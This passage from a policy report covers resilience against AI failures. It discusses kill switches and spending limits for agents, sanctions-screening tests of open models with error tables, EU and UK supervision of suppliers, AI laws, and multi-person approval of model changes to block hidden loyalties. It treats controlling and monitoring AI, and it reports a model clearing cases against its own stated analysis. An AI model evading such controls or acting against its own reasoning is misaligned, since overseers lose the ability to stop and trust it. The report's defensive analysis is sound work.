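If an agent can issue at most 60 refunds an hour, each of up to $200, three hours of errors could cost the organisation up to $36,000. Without the hourly limit, an agent issuing one $200 refund a second would reach that figure in three minutes.

The deployer also needs a way to stop the agent without going through the provider, which may be unreachable or may be the source of the trouble. The deployer can cancel the agent's passwords and keys, or have the payment system refuse the agent's requests. Both work whatever the model does next, provided the agent can't restore its own account. Todd Thiemann, an analyst quoted by ITPro, warns that agents' accounts depend on login systems too. If those are down, staff may be unable to cancel the passwords and keys, so the block in the payment system is a useful backup.

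Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. Yu thinks the hard part is undoing the agent's mistakes without also undoing legitimate work from the same period. That is much easier if every action carries a label showing which agent took it. Where an action can't be undone, such as sending money abroad, a person should approve it first or the system should hold it for a few hours.

The software around the agent also needs a rule for what to do when no answer arrives. Sandle (2026) argues in *When banking AI meets cloud failure* that the harder engineering problem for banks is keeping AI systems under control when the infrastructure around them breaks. For a payment check, the safe rule is to hold the payment and call a person, but holding ambulance calls could be the most dangerous choice, so a dispatch system should pass them to staff at once.

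### How many organisations have rehearsed?

In a good rehearsal, the organisation switches off its main model on an ordinary working day and leaves it off long enough for the fallback to handle real work. PwC's *Rising to the AI resilience challenge* also lists drift (gradual changes in a model's behaviour), overload and corruption as things to test. These failures are harder to spot than a shutdown, so a manager could slip known wrong answers into the work and time how long staff take to notice.

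The closest survey evidence comes from Keepit, a data backup company that questioned 301 IT decision-makers in six countries. According to CFOtech UK's *Keepit survey finds gap in AI disaster recovery plans* (2026), 94% were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents, but only 41% had changed those plans significantly as they adopted more AI. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) adds that 52% doubted whether the plans covered agents, and 33% had only partial control over how their organisation used them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 46% expressed both confidence and doubt, so the 94% figure deserves little weight.

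Monthly testing is a demanding standard, and only 32% of organisations tested their recovery plans that often, but around 90% had evaluated a large-scale data recovery at least once. Restoring data is a different skill from moving work to another model. Digitalisation World's *Addressing AI-driven gaps in disaster recovery planning* reports that organisations test the recovery of login systems less often than that of office software, although staff may need the login system to reach everything else.

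In the IBM survey, 71% of executives expected difficulty in switching their main AI vendor or model, and 56% thought moving their core AI systems to a different vendor would take at least six months. 81% said a seven-day outage at a main vendor would be severe or critical. If both estimates are right, an organisation that starts looking for a replacement after the failure can't switch in time. The estimates may be too pessimistic, because a fallback for a week only needs to handle urgent work. IBM (2026) also found that only 13% of 130 technology leaders in the UK and Ireland felt fully prepared for the number of agents they expected to deploy within a year.

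None of these surveys counts the organisations that have practised switching AI providers. Most of the measures publicly reported in 2026 fell short, such as Cursor's use of several suppliers during the September outages and the Pentagon's seven-month move away from Claude. Successful switches probably attract less attention, so the public record may be too pessimistic.

### A plan for a bank's sanctions checks

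Banks must check every customer against official lists of people under sanctions, and failures can bring fines of hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026). A name search raises an alert for any customer whose name resembles one on a list. Nearly all alerts are false, so a reviewer clears the obvious false matches and sends the rest to an investigator.

Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested whether open models could do the reviewer's job, using 1,200 invented customers based on people on the British and EU lists and 11,000 innocent ones. The written policy allowed a reviewer to clear a customer only if the date of birth conflicted with every listed date or the name was clearly a different one. Small date differences and spelling variants were not grounds for clearing. Huyut compared three models with a fixed rule that cleared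 customers only when the dates conflicted.

The last column of the table applies the results to a hypothetical bank that checks 2,000 customers a day and spends 15 minutes investigating each innocent customer flagged.

| Who clears the alerts | Listed people wrongly cleared, out of 1,097 | Innocent customers sent on, per 1,000 checked | Investigators' hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
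| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 16.9 | 8.5 |
| Date rule | 0 | 24.4 | 12.2 |
| Nobody (every alert goes to an investigator) | 0 | 135.5 | 67.8 |

The date rule is a good fallback here. If the model stopped, the bank would need about two investigators for the day, compared with about ten if it had no rule and sent everything on. Huyut suggests using the rule all the time, with a program judging dates and a model judging only names, but did not test that combination.

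The fixed rule also exposed a mistake in the experiment. Huyut's software had given 21 listed people dates that conflicted with the list. When they were included, the rule seemed to miss about as many people as the models did, and all three models passed a safety test that Huyut had set in advance. The table excludes these people, and without them none of the models passed.

The three models failed in different ways. DeepSeek mostly treated small date differences as conflicts, and Gemma mostly treated variants of a name as different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen cleared someone who should have been sent on according to its own analysis. A simple program could catch this by comparing its analysis with its decision. On this task, a rival model might catch many of the main model's mistakes, though Huyut did not report how many listed people more than one model missed.

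All of these arrangements depend on the name search, which failed to raise an alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed people. Most of those 83 had Arabic names in Turkish spelling. The search missed far more people than any model did, and no later fallback could recover them. The date rule's perfect score also depends on correct dates, so a listed person with a forged date of birth could get past it.

Payments need a different plan because the bank must check them almost immediately. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) reports that larger language models produced 92% fewer false alarms than the best fixed matching program and found 11% more true matches. But the models took almost half a second per comparison, while the fixed methods made 400 comparisons in about seven milliseconds. The paper proposes using a fixed program for the clear cases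 and a model only for the uncertain ones, which nearly halved the running time without losing accuracy.

The bank's plan might look like this, with invented time limits:

| Task | Longest interruption | If the model stops | If the model may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on new customers | One working day | Use the date rule, with two investigators | Stop the model and run the date rule on everyone it cleared |
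| Uncertain payments | 15 minutes | Hold them for staff to review | Stop the model, and review the payments it let through |

To detect a silent fault, the bank could slip 50 made-up listed people into each day's checks and stop the model if it clears five or more of them. If the model normally misses 2% of listed people, this test would cause a false alarm about once a year. If a bad update raised that rate to 20%, the test would have a 98% chance of catching it on the first day. Huyut also recommends that staff check a sample of the customers a model clears, because the dangerous mistakes are among them.

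If the bank notices only after five days, it has to recheck 10,000 customers with the date rule, which would send about 244 innocent people to investigators and take 61 hours. It can do this only if it kept the records. Payments are harder to correct because the money may already be gone.

The staffing figures are only illustrative. Huyut's test used synthetic customers and a sanctions list that was much larger relative to the number of customers than it would be at a real bank, so a real bank's alert rate would differ. A bank would have to repeat the test on its own records and time its own investigators before relying on the plan.

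## What can governments and AI companies do?

A bank can practise switching from one AI provider to another, but it usually can't find out whether both providers rent space in the same data centre. Governments can demand that information and make suppliers change how they work. They have gone furthest in finance, where one supplier's failure can disrupt many banks at once.

### How Europe and Britain supervise shared suppliers

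The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to register their technology contracts and lets supervisors designate the suppliers the industry depends on most as critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the EU's three financial supervisors did this. They used the registers to judge how important each supplier was to the financial system, whether it supported critical work and how easily firms could replace it. These criteria roughly cover dependence and switching time, but not how much a supplier's system can do without a human.

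In November 2025 the supervisors named 19 critical suppliers. They include the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, data centre operators, telecoms companies and financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. The law firm Morgan Lewis pointed out in *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) that some companies left off the list arguably met the criteria, and that a global outage struck on the day the list came out. The outage was at Cloudflare, which is not on the list. Supervisors may still reach such companies indirectly by checking how the 19 manage their subcontractors.

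PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* says the 19 listed providers face annual risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections. The supervisors planned to begin in 2026 with about 30 staff, fewer than two per provider, though national authorities also contribute people. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that risk managers doubted how much control the supervisors would have over American cloud companies.

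Under DORA, supervisors can only recommend changes to a critical supplier. If it withholds information or refuses an inspection, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months. If the supplier ignores a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it. When banks can't replace the supplier quickly, that order would cause the kind of stoppage DORA is supposed to prevent, so the threat is not very credible.

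Britain's regime for "critical third parties" gives regulators stronger powers over suppliers. The Treasury chooses the suppliers, and the Bank of England and two other regulators can then make and enforce rules for them, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle came under the regime in July 2026. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports that BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 followed in November. Regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system, and banks remain responsible for their own fallbacks.

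Outside suppliers caused about a third of the technology failures in the first annual DORA report, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). Even perfect supervision of suppliers would still have left about two-thirds of those failures.

### Are AI companies covered?

No company that sells only AI is on either list. Supervisors chose Google, which makes Gemini, as a cloud company. In December 2026, Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* quoted Marc Andries, who directs DORA's joint oversight, as saying AI companies were interested in joining the regime and would probably meet the criteria in future. He gave no timetable. PayTechLaw notes that suppliers can also apply to be included, so AI companies need not wait to be chosen.

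AI companies already count as ordinary suppliers under DORA. Its definition covers any outside company that provides software or data analysis, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* A bank's contract with an AI company must therefore include certain terms, such as the bank's rights to audit the company, get its data back and end the agreement. In July 2026, the European supervisors issued a statement on advanced AI models, setting out what banks should expect of their suppliers. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the statement put no new duties on the companies that make the models.

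When a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, supervisors can ask Amazon how it keeps its servers running, but they have no direct way to ask Anthropic how it tests an update that might change Claude's answers. In Britain, a committee of MPs recommended using the critical third party regime for AI providers as well as cloud companies, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026).

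There are reasons to start with cloud suppliers. In a 2026 survey of 196 British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the three largest cloud suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud relationships that firms reported, while the three largest providers of models through an API accounted for 54%, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Firms had also given AI little authority. Although 80% had deployed agents, only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy.

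However, the case for waiting is getting weaker. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the most important AI systems at these firms, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms had deep knowledge of the systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they built. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the detailed findings come from 105 firms that answered the full survey and do not describe the whole industry, but they are still better evidence than a vendor's poll.

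The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, warned in November 2024 that AI could make the financial system less stable through reliance on a few suppliers, similar behaviour by market participants, cyberattacks and poorly understood models. In October 2025 it found that authorities were still in the early stages of monitoring these problems and lacked good data.

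The European Systemic Risk Board monitors threats to the EU's whole financial system. In December 2025, its scientific committee argued that AI could worsen familiar weaknesses, partly because a few companies dominate and many firms use similar models. The committee's proposals included stronger circuit breakers (rules that halt trading when prices move too fast), changes to how much capital and cash banks must hold, and rules that make AI providers bear some of the risk.

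Circuit breakers pause trading when prices fall sharply, so they work even if every trader's model has made the same mistake. They are one of the few financial rules that limit the harm from shared errors, although they can also stop trading when the fall is justified. Extra capital would help a bank survive its losses, but it wouldn't help a hospital whose AI had missed a tumour.

### Rules for AI models

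The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. The European Commission can also apply the label to a smaller model because of its reach, and a model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. Reach is a crude measure of dependence, since 10,000 businesses might use a model only to polish emails.

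Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. An outage counts as a serious incident only if it does severe damage, such as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The three-hour failures of September 2026 would almost certainly not qualify. The code of practice that helps companies comply focuses on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation, so the Act deals mainly with compromise and misuse. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

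California's law on advanced AI took effect in January 2026. It makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also explain how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours.

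In September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so its value depends on what the auditors may examine, whether they publish their findings and whether failing an audit has consequences.

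Britain may soon have the power to investigate security incidents involving AI. The government proposed this in October 2026 as an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world and punish those that refused. Under the bill, a developer could become a "critical supplier" if an energy company used its model.

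Smith's main objection is that more rules would delay access to the best models. She cites research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The figures don't show how many of those delays regulation caused. A delay does little harm to a hospital that depends on an existing model, but it could hurt security teams trying to keep up with attackers.

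| Measure | Failures it mainly addresses | Does it bind AI companies? | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Stoppage and compromise | Through banks' contracts | Direct supervision of 19 suppliers, none of them AI-only |
| UK critical third parties | Stoppage and compromise | Only those the Treasury names | Nine suppliers, none of them AI-only |
| EU AI Act | Compromise and misuse | Yes | Fines possible since August 2026 |
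| California's law | Compromise and misuse | Yes, the largest | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Compromise and misuse | Yes, the largest | Starts in January 2027 |
| White House accord | Depends on the audits | No | Signed in September 2026 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Compromise | Possibly, as critical suppliers | Still before Parliament in late November |

Most of these measures are too new to have much of an enforcement record, and none requires anyone to check whether models from different companies make the same mistakes.

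### A register of critical dependence

A register would have to track models as well as contracts to reveal AI dependence. It should also record how long each essential service took to switch to its fallback in its last test.

Suppose a city's 12 hospitals buy triage tools from four suppliers, none of which serves more than four hospitals. The register shows that three of the suppliers, which together serve ten hospitals, use the same model. Eight of those ten would need longer to switch than their patients could wait. The model is therefore a single point of failure for eight hospitals, even though the market for triage tools looks competitive.

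Such a register would go out of date quickly and cost a lot to maintain. It could start with services that can't tolerate a day's interruption, and with the largest users. In the British survey, ten firms had 62% of the most important AI systems, so covering a few organisations would capture a large share of the risk. A more serious objection is that attackers could use the register to find a country's weak points, so regulators would have to protect it and publish only totals.

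### Testing models together

Regulators and AI companies mostly test models one at a time. They could instead test groups of models for correlated errors, as Kim and colleagues did, and for shared security weaknesses, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did.

The testing would be fairly cheap. Ten models make 45 pairs to compare, but the tester has to run each model only once on each question. Collecting enough mistakes is harder. If two models share errors on 1% of questions, a test of 10,000 questions would find about 100 shared errors, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. Someone also has to write 10,000 questions with reliable answers and keep them secret so that companies don't train on them.

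Government testers could do this if companies gave them access to unreleased models. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models from several companies, but it needs American companies' cooperation. For a time in 2026, the US government required the institute to get White House approval before seeing new models. The institute regained access in October, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked how long this would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

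It is less clear what a regulator should do with a bad result. Forcing companies to make their models different could make some models worse, and two models that are nearly always right will agree most of the time. A better response would be to warn deployers which pairs of models are poor checks on each other, and to require a different kind of check, such as a fixed program, where a shared mistake could kill someone. The testers should also withhold details of any attack that works on several models until the providers have fixed it.

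### Competition and portability

Competition rules could make it easier to leave a provider. Geer and colleagues wanted to cap Microsoft's share at 50% in critical industries, but a similar cap would probably have no effect in British finance. The three largest model providers there together have 54% of API relationships, so the largest is almost certainly below 50%. In an industry where one provider was far ahead, a cap could force a customer such as a hospital to choose a worse model.

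Rules on portability are more promising. DORA requires contracts to let banks recover their data, but prompts and automated workflows are also hard to move, as the Pentagon found with Claude. Governments could require providers to let customers export their prompts, tool settings, test results and conversation histories in a common format. Customers would still have to test the replacement, because another model may not respond properly to the same prompts.

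A common format could create a shared weakness if most customers relied on one program to use it, much as LiteLLM's users did. Regulators should therefore require a common standard but allow many programs to implement it, so that a fault in one program does not affect everyone.

Faster security fixes involve a similar trade-off. Denis Beau of the Bank of France said at the event Reuters covered that regulators could consider deadlines for installing security patches, because AI finds flaws so quickly. A deadline would give attackers less time, but it would also push more organisations to change their systems in the same week, as they did after the PHP flaws. Deadlines should leave time to test a patch on a few machines first.

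### Could public computing provide a fallback?

Governments could run open models on public machines as a backup for ambulance services or hospitals that lose their usual provider. The EU has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand computing capacity and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The European Parliament's researchers found gaps in the official study of the act's effects, including its impact on electricity grids, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*.

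Britain has announced an AI package worth more than £600 million, part of it to support homegrown AI. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* lists £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £60 million for cyber defences, which leaves less than half for everything else. The whole package equals about eight days of the payments Anthropic has agreed to make to SpaceXAI for computing once all the capacity is available. Britain can't match the leading companies with that, but a fallback only has to handle urgent work acceptably.

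The capacity a public fallback needs depends on whether users will need it at the same time. Suppose 200 hospitals each have a 1% chance of needing it at any moment. If their failures are independent, capacity for eight hospitals will be enough more than 99.9% of the time. But if all 200 use the same provider and it goes down, they will all need the fallback at once. A fallback meant for such outages would be too small if it were sized for ordinary days.

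Keeping capacity idle for 200 hospitals is expensive, so the government could use it for research that can stop at short notice and give hospitals priority in an emergency. The government would also control the fallback, so if it ordered hospitals to stop using a private model, it could switch off the public one as well. Public capacity is therefore a better safeguard against outages and bankruptcies than against the government itself.

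### Notice before withdrawal

A legally required notice period would give organizations time to switch when an AI provider decides to stop serving them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms, already requires contracts for critical work to include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. A similar rule could protect hospitals and emergency services, which DORA does not cover.

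The notice period should depend on how long customers need to switch. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days, while most executives in the IBM survey expected that moving their core AI systems would take at least six months. But a six-month rule for every customer would make providers keep old models running on expensive chips for people who could switch in an afternoon. It might also discourage small providers from serving hospitals.

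Advance notice can't always be required, because a provider or a government may need to stop a dangerous system at once, as the government claimed with Fable 5. Any provider or government that skips the notice should have to justify doing so soon afterwards to someone independent. Otherwise, a provider could describe a commercial dispute as an emergency.

A bankrupt provider can't keep a promise to continue its service. To prepare for that, a provider could leave a copy of its model weights with an independent host, which would run the model for essential customers if the provider failed. The copy would give thieves another place to steal the weights from, so the arrangement would suit ordinary models better than a model with the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

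Providers could also give notice before they change a model's behaviour. Keeping the previous version available for a few weeks would let a bank compare the two on its own cases before switching.

### Who can change a deployed model?

AI companies could require several people to approve each change to a model that millions of people use, so that no one person could quietly alter it. The rule would have to cover system prompts, training data, reward signals and the classifiers that block requests, because a change to any of them can alter the answers. It would guard against careless edits as well as hidden loyalties, which some people worry could help someone stage a coup.

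Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of harmful changes. Two independent reviewers would both miss only 1%. But if both report to the executive who wants a change, they may both approve it no matter how harmful it is, and the second review would add almost no protection. At least one reviewer should therefore report to someone else, such as a board committee.

The usual objection to requiring approval for changes is that it slows urgent repairs. To reduce the delay, a company could let one engineer restore a recently approved version without permission but require two people to approve anything new. Old settings can be dangerous, as xAI found in July 2025, so the company would need to keep a short list of versions that are safe to restore.

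Some companies have adopted parts of this. In May 2025 xAI promised to review changes to Grok's instructions, and Anthropic said it required two people to authorise access to its model weights. Anthropic's rule guards against theft, but it wouldn't stop an employee from changing the system prompt, which doesn't require access to the weights. xAI's promise is closer to the proposal, but it covers instructions rather than training.

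Both measures depend mainly on the companies' own statements. Outsiders could partly check xAI's statements against Grok's published instructions, but those turned out to be incomplete. The auditors promised in the White House accord could do better if companies let them compare the approval records with the model actually running. They could pick 50 recent changes at random and ask who approved each one. If a tenth of changes had skipped review, the auditors would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one. They would probably miss a single hidden change among thousands, so companies would also need software that blocks any change without the required signatures.
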